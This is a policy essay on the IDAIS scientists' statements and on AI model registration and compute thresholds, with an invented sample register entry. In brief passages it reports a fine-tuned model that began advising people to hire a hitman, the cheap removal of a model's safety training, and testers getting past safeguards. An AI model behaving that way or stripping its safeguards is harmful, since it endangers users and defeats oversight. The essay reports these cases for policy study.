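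The meetings last two to four days. In Beijing, participants discussed technical research and possible regulation on the first day, then used those discussions to finish the statement. In Venice, the opening sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, which became the main parts of the text. Tsinghua University says that in London the scientists and governance experts drafted the statement together before signing it. These accounts do not explain who writes the first draft, how participants settle disputes over wording, or whether anyone refuses to sign. Attendees do not necessarily sign. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai but does not list him as a signatory.

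The number of signatories rose from 19 at Oxford to about thirty in Venice and Shanghai. Many of them are not AI scientists. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Several signatories work in the industry, including the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, who both signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. The Forum's staff also sign the statements.

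On the second day in Beijing, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives and presented their red lines. In Shanghai, they presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Policymakers joined the Venice meeting on its second day to receive the text and discuss strategy. IDAIS does not name the officials, and it reports no comparable meeting with American officials at any of the first four dialogues, although the United States has the most companies to regulate.

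### The Pugwash precedent

These meetings follow a model from the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons as human beings rather than as citizens of rival states. About thirty people met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and further conferences followed. Noema credits them with influencing several agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Beijing signatories invoked this history when they wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe.

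The comparison with Pugwash is more useful as an argument for talks between scientists than as a forecast of their results. Scientists who trust each other can work out whether a measure is technically possible before diplomats argue about it, and they can keep talking when official relations are bad. But six years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the test ban, and the London signatories thought some of the dangers they described would arrive within a year. Persuading a government was also enough for nuclear weapons because governments owned them, whereas most frontier models belong to companies, which can move to another country or lobby against a law.

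Nathan Gardels, who wrote the Noema article, answers the last point by arguing that because money and national rivalry now drive AI, only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct its course. But he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and not every signatory is disinterested. His article also places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where governments held their summit, instead of Ditchley Park, a small mistake that makes the scientists seem closer to the governments than they were.

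### Who is in the room, and what the wording hides

The dialogues are open to criticism because the organisers choose the guests. If they invite people who already think AI could be catastrophic, the guests' agreement on that point is weak evidence of what AI scientists in general believe. The same names recur from one statement to the next. None of the first four signatory lists includes anyone working at an institution in Africa, Latin America or India, even though the signatories propose rules that would affect access to global markets.

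A defender can answer that the meetings are negotiations, so the participants need not be a random sample of scientists. On this view, it is surprising that Chinese and Western scientists could agree on anything so specific when their governments distrust each other. I find this convincing as a defense of the statements themselves, but it does not support Noema's description of Venice as the "first-ever consensus among leading scientists from both East and West". The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues is a better source on the state of scientific opinion, because governments nominated its advisory panel.

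A consensus text can also hide disagreement, as the conveners' remarks at Oxford show. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before both training and deployment. Russell said that developers who couldn't do so should not be able to build or deploy their systems, "Full stop." Yao spoke of working together as a global community, and Zhang of investing in safety research. They all signed a statement that developers should satisfy regulators before deployment and *during* training, which is weaker than what Bengio wanted.

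Vague wording lets people sign who would reject a precise version, but it leaves whoever writes the law to resolve the disagreement. The signatories could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing short individual comments alongside each statement, as judges publish separate opinions. They would lose some of the effect of speaking with one voice, and participants from countries where public dissent is risky might prefer not to comment.

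A harder complaint to answer is that the main evidence of the organisers' success comes from the organisers themselves. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement. There are good reasons not to name them, because officials speak more freely in private. But officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything, and IDAIS does not report any decision that followed.

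### Testing influence by dates

A law may resemble a proposal because legislators read the proposal, because the same people advised on both, or because both were copied from something older. The order of events rules out some of these explanations.

| Date | Event | Connection to the three measures |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Registration and incident reports for high-risk systems |
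| July 2023 | Hadfield and colleagues and Anderljung and colleagues publish their proposals | Registration of large models |
| 15 August 2023 | China's rules on generative AI services take effect | Filing duties for some public services |
| 24 October 2023 | Bengio and colleagues publish their paper | All three measures |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the US executive order on AI | Reports on very large training runs |
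| 31 October 2023 | CHAI publishes the Oxford statement | All three measures |
| 1 November 2023 | Governments agree the Bletchley Declaration | None as a commitment |

The Oxford statement came out too late to have caused the US order, which Biden had signed the day before, or China's rules, which had applied since August. It is also very unlikely to have changed the Bletchley Declaration, because the governments would have had to reopen their text overnight.

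The July proposals are more likely to have influenced the US order. As *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) explains, the order required developers to tell the federal government about their training activities, their red-teaming results and who held the model weights. These duties initially applied above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. The 10²⁶ figure also appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Hadfield and her co-authors had also suggested that the government could start under existing law and put the Department of Commerce in charge, and the order did both.

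These matches suggest influence, but each has another possible explanation. Anderljung and colleagues took 10²⁶ from an existing estimate of how much training compute would exceed that of any model yet trained, so officials who wanted to cover only future models could have reached the same figure without reading the paper. Commerce was an obvious choice because it already handled export controls and technology standards. California's legislators used the 10²⁶ figure again two years later.

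The European Union's draft law also influenced the scientists' proposals. Hadfield and her co-authors knew that it would require companies to enter details of foundation models in a public database. They wrote their proposal partly as an alternative, with confidential entries and no further duties. The register that the scientists later requested was therefore partly a response to the draft law.

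### Following the people

Cuéllar's work is the strongest evidence that the proposals influenced governments. He co-wrote the registry article in July 2023 and signed the Venice statement in September 2024. Later that month, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a small group of experts, including Cuéllar, for advice on what to do instead. Cuéllar co-led the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach of SB 53, California's later and less strict frontier AI law, to that report, and says that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

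The reasoning is much the same throughout. In 2023 Cuéllar and his co-authors wanted governments to gather basic information before deciding on heavier rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, with companies disclosing what they do and public bodies checking their claims. But the law relies on company disclosures and incident reports rather than the national register that Cuéllar had proposed. He also co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, as a former president of the institution that published it, so the account of the law's origins is partly his own. He now works at Anthropic, which the law regulates.

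Even if Cuéllar did shape the law, the Venice statement may not have contributed anything, because he had published his views fourteen months before he signed it. He more likely brought the same ideas to both Venice and California than learnt them in Venice. Dawn Song's career also suggests that the same experts brought their ideas to both scientists' statements and government work. She co-wrote the October 2023 paper, signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, and later advised on *Trust but Verify*. Governments and conference organisers often turn to the same few well-known experts.

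Bengio had a more formal role in Europe, where from September 2024 he chaired one of the four working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. His group covered technical measures to reduce risk, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. They could therefore influence, in more detail than any IDAIS statement contains, how companies would carry out their duties under the AI Act, which the EU had adopted before the groups first met. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and which recommends no specific policies. He has these positions because he is one of the most cited scientists alive, and he would probably have them if he had never signed a statement.

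Some signatories hold posts in the bodies that write rules or standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, chaired the European committee responsible for AI standards. Karine Perset, an Oxford signatory, worked at the OECD, which convened experts to design a common framework for reporting AI incidents. The director of Singapore's AI safety institute signed in Beijing and Venice, and a senior official of the government's media and technology authority signed in Venice. An official who signs a text asking states to set up registers can bring it to their ministry quickly, but may also have kept out anything the ministry would dislike.

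In China, the line between academic and official advice is thin. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and are probably the signatories closest to the people who draft China's technical rules. They signed the 2025 Shanghai statement on deception, whose summary mentions neither registration nor incident reporting, but not the Beijing or Venice statements, which asked for registration. China already had its own filing system by the time of the first dialogue, so the Chinese participants may have found registration familiar and easy to accept.

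## Registering a model: what it means, and the case for and against

A registration law must specify what someone has to register, when, with what information, and what happens if they don't. Proposals for AI registers differ on all four points, so two people who both support "registration" may want different rules.

Registration could apply to a company, a training run, a model, a service or a particular use. Most of the scientists' proposals concern models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply frontier AI rules to companies instead. They point out that a product often combines several models with other software, and that some dangers, such as an insider sabotaging a developer's safety systems, have little to do with any one model. Their rules might apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research passes a set sum. *Law at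 the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering much smaller units, individual AI agents, and registered agents would not deal with unregistered ones.

The timing of registration affects how much a developer can report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run, when they can describe only their plans. Just before release, they can report measurements. Some registers accept entries after the event. In the United States, for example, a lobbyist for a foreign government has ten days to register after agreeing to do the work. Registers also differ in the information they require, from an address to a technical file, and in their penalties, from a reminder letter to a ban on sales.

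If a complete and truthful form alarms the official who reads it, the official can refuse permission under a licensing law, but under a registration law must find another law that allows action. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a licensing scheme, with separate licences for training a large model, running a large data centre and building applications on a licensed model. A scheme's name is a poor guide to its type because, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, regulators use the two words loosely. Pesticide "registration" in the United States, for example, involves a government decision on whether the benefits justify the risks.

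Voluntary disclosure differs from both because the developer decides what to say. It usually takes the form of a model card, a document published alongside a model that describes its uses, limits and test results. Companies are not fined for leaving something out of a model card, whereas a developer registering a model must answer fixed questions or face a penalty. But the register entry may go only to the government, so the public can learn more from a good model card than from a register.

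### The 2024 design and a sample entry

The most detailed design is in *AI Model Registries*, which McKernon and colleagues wrote in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. They decided for now against requiring registration before public release, because early figures are unreliable and developers abandon many models before that point.

The table shows how an invented company, Larkspur Systems, might register an invented model called Heron 2. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

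| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkspur Systems Ltd; company number, legal structure, address, emergency contact |
| Model | Heron family, version 2; release planned for 1 February 2027 |
| Openness | Closed: weights, code and training data all private |
| Size | 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active on average for a given input |
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, of which 0.3 × 10²⁶ came after pre-training |
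| Training data | 50 trillion tokens; text, labelled images of people, recordings of voices |
| Architecture | General type of network, number and types of layers; accepts text, images and sound |
| Hardware | Rented cluster with a capacity of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second; name of cloud provider |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, source code and private training data |
| Tests | Methods and scores for cyber and biology tests; testers got past the safeguards in 14 of 400 attempts |
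| Purpose | Answers questions, writes and runs computer code |
| Monitoring | Weekly count of blocked requests about weapons; the level that triggers a review; when staff would call the authorities |

Compute and size must be accurate to within 10%, and the amount of data to within 5%. An official could also check the figures against one another. A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For Heron this gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the compute in the entry once later training is subtracted. The cluster would need about 87 days to do all the training at 40% of its rated speed. If Larkspur had halved its compute figure to stay under a threshold, that figure would be inconsistent with the others. A company that falsified all the figures consistently would still pass this check.

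McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave out the location of hardware, because disclosing it could help a saboteur. Their summary lists the provenance of training data among the fields, but their detailed recommendations would not require sources or copyright status at first, because they expect developers to oppose this. They also require no particular tests, only details of whatever tests the developer ran. A company that tested little would therefore have less to report than one that tested thoroughly, although an official might ask about the gap.

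Developers would have to confirm or correct each entry twice a year. They could group similar models into a family and report a new version by name alone, unless it exceeded the family's previous best by some margin, such as 20%, in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. The proposal is inconsistent about age, giving both two years and three as the point at which a new version needs a full entry of its own. The margin also leaves a loophole: if each version becomes the new baseline, four successive increases of 19% would double the compute without requiring a full submission. The twice-yearly update should reveal this, though it could be up to six months late.

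Almost everything in the register would be confidential and open only to approved officials. The public could look up only whether a model was registered. Businesses would need that information because the design keeps the 2023 rule against using unregistered models, relies on it as the main means of enforcement, and fines businesses that fail to check. A customer who finds no entry can't tell whether the model is unlawful or merely too small to require registration, so McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee their models' status in contracts.

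Developers themselves would face daily fines or fines set as a share of annual turnover. A fixed sum that would ruin a university team might be trivial for a large company. The designers don't choose a percentage, but they cite European privacy law, which allows up to 4%. They also suggest a logo that registered developers could display. This seems unwise, because many buyers would take a government logo to mean that someone had found the model safe, when it would show only that the developer had filed a registration form.

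### Registers in other industries

McKernon and colleagues draw on several registers that governments already run. With the pesticide example from Guha and colleagues, they compare as follows.

| Register | What goes in | What officials can do besides keeping the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | Manufacturing sites and products; a new drug before clinical trials begin | Review the drug before sale and collect reports of harm afterwards |
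| Pesticides (US) | The product, before manufacture | Approve or refuse it |
| Chemicals (EU) | Identity, uses and toxicity of substances above one tonne a year | Evaluate the file, require special authorisation, restrict the substance |
| Products containing nuclear material (US) | Design, function, radiation safety and limits on use | Inspect manufacturers |
| Dangerous pathogens and toxins (US) | Which ones a laboratory handles, who has access, security measures | Inspect the laboratory and check people's backgrounds |

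These precedents show that companies can operate under quite demanding registers, including ones that hold trade secrets. They are weaker evidence that registration alone improves safety, because in every case officials also have other powers. McKernon and colleagues leave such powers out because they consider AI testing too immature to support binding standards. Toxicologists have established methods for testing whether a chemical is poisonous, but no equivalent exists for frontier models.

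A register has one use even without further powers. Guha and colleagues point out that officials who receive reports of harm must be able to tell when two reports concern the same product. If one hospital complains about "the Heron assistant" and another about a triage tool built on Heron 2, a unique identifier lets officials connect the complaints.

### The argument from visibility

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives the most recent version of the main argument for registration. She borrows the idea of "legibility" from James Scott, who described how states needed maps and fixed surnames before they could tax land and people. The argument has four premises:

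1. Advanced AI could cause severe harm.
2. Governments can't see that harm coming.
3. Voluntary disclosure will not solve the problem.
4. Registration would supply the missing information at an acceptable cost.

**Severe harm.** *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Guha and colleagues recall a similar panic over synthetic biology in 2010, which came to little. They also found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers towards a pandemic virus as chatbots had in a widely reported student exercise. They suggest that controlling laboratory materials might do more good than registering models.

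The case for a register doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the probability, though. Hadfield would set the threshold where the government's knowledge ends, whether or not danger begins there. Hinton and Bengio think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks the idea is ridiculous. Officials need their own evidence to judge between them. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are wary of rules aimed at particular models, still say reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. The Wikipedia comparison is also weaker now. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, now describes the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from frontier models as very much real. The point about laboratory materials is stronger, but a government can both screen DNA orders and keep a register.

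A car regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but Hadfield argues that nobody outside the developer can do this with a frontier model, because the methods are trade secrets and no university can afford to reproduce the training. Until recently, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments learnt of a new frontier model when its developer announced it, unless the company chose to tell them earlier.

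Developers can't predict their models' behavior very well either. Hadfield mentions a model that began advising unhappy spouses to hire a hitman after researchers trained it further on examples of insecure code. No form completed beforehand would have listed that behavior. But officials with a register could see information about many companies' models, while each developer can only guess what its rivals have built. If Larkspur found that Heron could plan a serious cyberattack, officials could ask every developer with a model of similar size to look for the same ability. This would work better if developers ran comparable tests, which the 2024 design leaves to their discretion.

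**Voluntary disclosure.** *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the size of the fall means little because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added new companies. As a group, the companies were most secretive about training data and compute, two of the main fields in the proposed register. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

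The index covers only what companies tell the public, and they may well tell governments more. The voluntary American framework of June 2026 lets developers share models with federal evaluators. The Hoover Institution describes the order behind it as a scaled-back version of a draft that the president had withdrawn. A company can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes inconvenient. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

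A voluntary system also gives officials the least information about the companies with the most to hide. A compulsory system has a milder version of the same weakness, since a dishonest developer may not register. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues saw some value in this, because failing to register would mark out the developers who deserve a closer look. That only works if officials can find out about the unregistered model some other way.

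### What it would cost

The last premise is the most vulnerable. Guha and colleagues, including Cuéllar, who had co-written the original registry proposal, fear that burdensome rules would concentrate development in large companies and hold back the open-source researchers who produce much of the public knowledge about these models. The usual reply is to set the threshold high. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that training a model at the top of the range costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a rule aimed there would not cover small developers, even without a special exemption. This is convincing for general-purpose models, as long as someone keeps the threshold up to date, but less so for specialised ones. The 2024 design suggests a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on sensitive data such as biological sequences, and about 53 of the A100 chips described earlier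 could reach that in ten weeks at full speed. Many start-ups and universities could afford this, and they would need a shorter registration form.

Leaks are a more serious worry than the proposal's supporters tend to admit. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, and answer that the register should not hold enough detail for anyone to copy a model. Yet their list of desirable test results includes successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A thief would learn far more from a description of the 14 attempts that worked on Heron than from its parameter count. It would be safer for the register to hold only the totals and for an official to read the details at the developer's premises.

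Opponents also expect registration to turn into licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door", but on the same page they list licensing, restricted access and mandatory off-switches among the policies it could make possible. Hadfield's version already goes partway to licensing, because she would let the government suspend a model's registration, and so halt its commercial use, if serious enough risks came to light. Unlike under a licence, the developer would not need permission to start, but the opponents are right that it could stay in business only as long as the government allowed it. Legislators who want just a register could limit removal to cases of missing or false information, and deal with dangerous models in a separate law with its own standard of proof and right of appeal.

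Another risk is that regulators may not check what developers file or enforce the rules. Organisations that run clinical trials in the United States must report their results to a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of trials had broken the reporting rules. Delays could cost thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to impose penalties. AI developers' claims would be harder to check than whether a trial result is missing, and there would be many models to cover. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 when the article was written.

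A high threshold keeps the register to a few dozen entries, which a small office can manage. There is also some evidence that registration improves honesty without close inspection, as hedge funds appear to have misreported less once they had to register. But customers can check only that an entry exists, so the government needs staff who can tell when Heron's figures don't add up. A legislature that won't pay for such staff would do better not to collect the forms. Guha and colleagues usefully suggest asking whether the information will feed into a decision the government has to make.

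### An open-weight model with thousands of derivatives

Suppose Larkspur had published Heron's weights, and within a year other people had posted 5,000 modified versions. The 2024 design counts both the original training and any later training towards a model's compute, so all 5,000 would pass the threshold that Heron passed, including one that a student made over a weekend. The student might have to set up a company, because the designers want every registrant to have a recognised legal form. Grouping models into families would not help much, since it seems intended for a developer's own versions, and Larkspur cannot know who has copied its model.

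Excluding minor modifications can leave out dangerous ones. McKernon and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Removing Heron's refusals would take almost no extra compute, so a rule based on added compute would miss the change. ControlAI's proposal to automatically approve applications that bring no significant increase in capability could also miss it, because the model would be more willing to carry out harmful requests but no more capable.

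A workable rule would require any business that offers a derivative model as a service to name the parent model. Officials could then warn every business offering a derivative of Heron about a fault in it. A register could not cover private copies. If officials removed Heron from the register, law-abiding companies would stop using it, but copies already downloaded would still run.

### A model used only inside its developer

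The 2024 design requires registration only when the public gets access to a model, so Larkspur would never have to register Heron if it kept the model for its own engineers. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model could escape during testing or be stolen, and in the long run they want governments to examine models before release. They chose public release as the trigger because it requires less of officials and companies. That compromise was reasonable in 2024, but it looks worse since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

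Enforcement through customers also fails here, because there are no customers. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should cover purely internal use, such as when a firm downloads an open-weight model for its own staff.

Two-stage registration would close most of this gap. Before a large training run, the developer would send a one-page notice giving a contact, the planned compute and the location of the work. It would complete the full entry before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. If it abandoned the run, it would have nothing more to file. There would still be disputes over where testing ends and use begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach has an advantage here because it would cover Larkspur based on its spending, whatever Larkspur called its engineers' work with Heron.

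### A foreign model used through the internet

Suppose Larkspur is based in a country without a register and sells access to Heron worldwide. A fine based on turnover is hard to collect from a company with no local office or bank account. Hadfield would instead bar local businesses from using unregistered models, so a foreign developer would have to register to sell to them. This gives a large market considerable power, but Larkspur might stop serving a small country. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments recognise each other's registers to spare developers duplicate paperwork. This might also make a small market more worth serving.

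But buyers often don't know which model a product uses. A law firm might subscribe to a translation tool without realising that it sends every document to Heron. Hadfield suggests that software could check a model's registration each time a program calls the model, so the tool would stop working if Heron had no valid entry. The agent register in *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on a similar automatic refusal.

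Neither method would stop a private individual with a foreign account, and McKernon and colleagues think prosecuting ordinary users would waste public money. Even if Larkspur did register, the accuracy of its information would be hard to check, because inspectors have no right to enter a building in another country. Larkspur's own government might also forbid it to answer, since the training figures and known weaknesses of a frontier model would interest any foreign intelligence service.

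## Deciding which models are covered

Larkspur would have to register Heron 2 only because the model was above the register's threshold. Officials receive no entry for a model below it, so the choice of threshold matters more than any field on the form. The Oxford signatories of IDAIS wanted a capability threshold, based on what a model can do. The Beijing signatories accepted "compute or capability thresholds". Legislators have mostly chosen compute thresholds, and in California and New York they have added a test of the developer's revenue.

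### The lines in current law

The EU uses two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, EU law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on further duties. Rijo explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this definition does not mention compute, the 10²⁵ figure is a proxy for a capability threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that is below that figure.

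California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both states count later training and fine-tuning as well as the original run. Both states reserve the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Revenue is a poor measure of who can build something dangerous, though it is a reasonable measure of who can afford lawyers and safety staff. If Larkspur had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing yet, it could train Heron and still avoid the heaviest duties. Those duties would begin the year after its sales rose sharply, when the model might already be out of date.

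Proposals for international agreements vary far more than the laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which contain compute figures. The thresholds above which training would be banned range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the lowest threshold for licensing or monitoring is 10²² FLOP. The thousandfold range for bans suggests that the figures reflect their proposers' caution as much as any measurement of danger.

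### Working out a model's training compute

The rule of thumb for pre-training mentioned earlier is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³), the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. The developer could train the model on about 42 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is close to this example, with 405 billion parameters and training compute that the research group Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

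The formula uses the number of active parameters. For Heron, entering all 2.4 trillion parameters instead of the 400 billion active ones would overstate its pre-training compute sixfold.

The other method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. At 40% of their rated speed, about 33,000 of the A100 chips described earlier would need 100 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the results of the two methods to check what developers declare, in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service.

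Neither method determines which computation counts toward the total. Erben and colleagues recommend including all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model, with a short list of exceptions. A developer may use an older model to write training examples for a new one, or merge two models into one, and someone then has to decide how much of the earlier computation counts toward the new model's total.

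The EU has a simpler rule for models that other people modify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For Heron, that threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so neither the student with a weekend derivative nor someone who removed Heron's refusals using little compute would have to file anything.

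### How many models are above each line

As of June 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. Only two had numerical estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶.

Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, because developers publish so little. Where it lacks details of the model or the hardware, it often estimates compute from test scores, based on how the two are related in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch could not confidently say whether another 22 models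 were above or below the threshold. Officials who relied on public information would therefore often be unsure whom their law covered, which is a good reason to make developers report their compute.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 extend the count.

| Line | Count in spring or mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 (Epoch AI) | 103–306 by the end of 2028, median 165 (Kumar and Manning) |
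| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 (Kumar and Manning) | About 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (Epoch AI); 45–148 by the end of 2028, median 81 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10% of the largest training run so far | No count given | 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from a projection of the total compute companies would use for AI, growing about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their ranges are 90% intervals.

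Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead first projected the size of the largest single training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then used the historical pattern to estimate how many models would fall at each level of compute below that maximum. Its median forecast implies that about 30 models will be above the American threshold at the end of 2026, while its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for AI investment give 10 and 80.

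The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they rely on the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The database includes only notable models that their developers have announced, so it omits secret internal models. It also does not count fine-tuned variants separately.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because the largest training runs keep growing. In Epoch's median scenario they grow 4.6-fold a year, so in about eighteen months a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth of the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning therefore also consider a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run so far. This would cover a fairly steady number of models, which fits Erben and colleagues' aim of using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced. But a developer might not know whether it was covered,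 because that would depend on the size of the largest run, which a rival might not have disclosed.

The EU has not yet changed its threshold, which Rijo's October explainer still gives as 10²⁵. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption, according to the same article. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens more models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi's 2026 article, *AI model providers'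 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, calls it outdated).

### Why compute can mislead

Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. Drawing on estimates from 2024 to 2026, *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability at between threefold and sixtyfold. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, developers could reach it with 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. A government that wants to catch every model with that ability has to keep lowering its threshold, which would eventually cover models that people train on a few ordinary machines.

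France and Germany can be right that the EU threshold is too low, and *The Closing Window* can also be right that compute thresholds have to fall, because they have different aims. France and Germany want a short list of the most advanced models, while *The Closing Window* is concerned with finding every model that could do a particular kind of damage. No single threshold can do both for long. Erben and colleagues choose the short list because following a fixed capability gets steadily harder as algorithms improve. That is sensible for a register meant to show governments what is new, but it leaves a gap. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it may be far below the moving threshold.

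Distillation makes it easier to reach a given capability while staying below a compute threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a small "student" model trained on the answers of a large "teacher" model can keep much of the teacher's performance. The student's own training may use very little compute, so it looks harmless if regulators count only that training, but adding the teacher's compute would treat every small model that learned from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. Neither method is satisfactory, and a developer that has secretly distilled a rival's model through its public website will not know how much compute the teacher used.

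In reinforcement learning after pre-training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Making the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering customers, so it is unclear how much of it counts as "training". The formula that multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens leaves this computation out altogether. Epoch declined to use test scores to estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which rely on this kind of training, because the usual relationship between scores and compute may not hold for them.

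These models also compute for longer when they answer. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many times and keep the best result. The EU threshold, the American order of 2023 and the UK's plans all leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. According to a report cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, AI companies already use about four times as much compute to run models as to train them.

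That paper suggests a combined score:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at the time of use)

The weights *a* and *b* set how much each kind of compute counts. If they are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute can get the same score by using a hundred times as much compute per answer, as in the example above. The score is more informative than training compute alone, but it is hard to turn into a legal threshold. Training compute is more or less fixed when the model is released, but each customer decides how much compute the model uses on each question. The same model would therefore have many scores, and the highest would depend on how much money the customer with the largest budget could spend.

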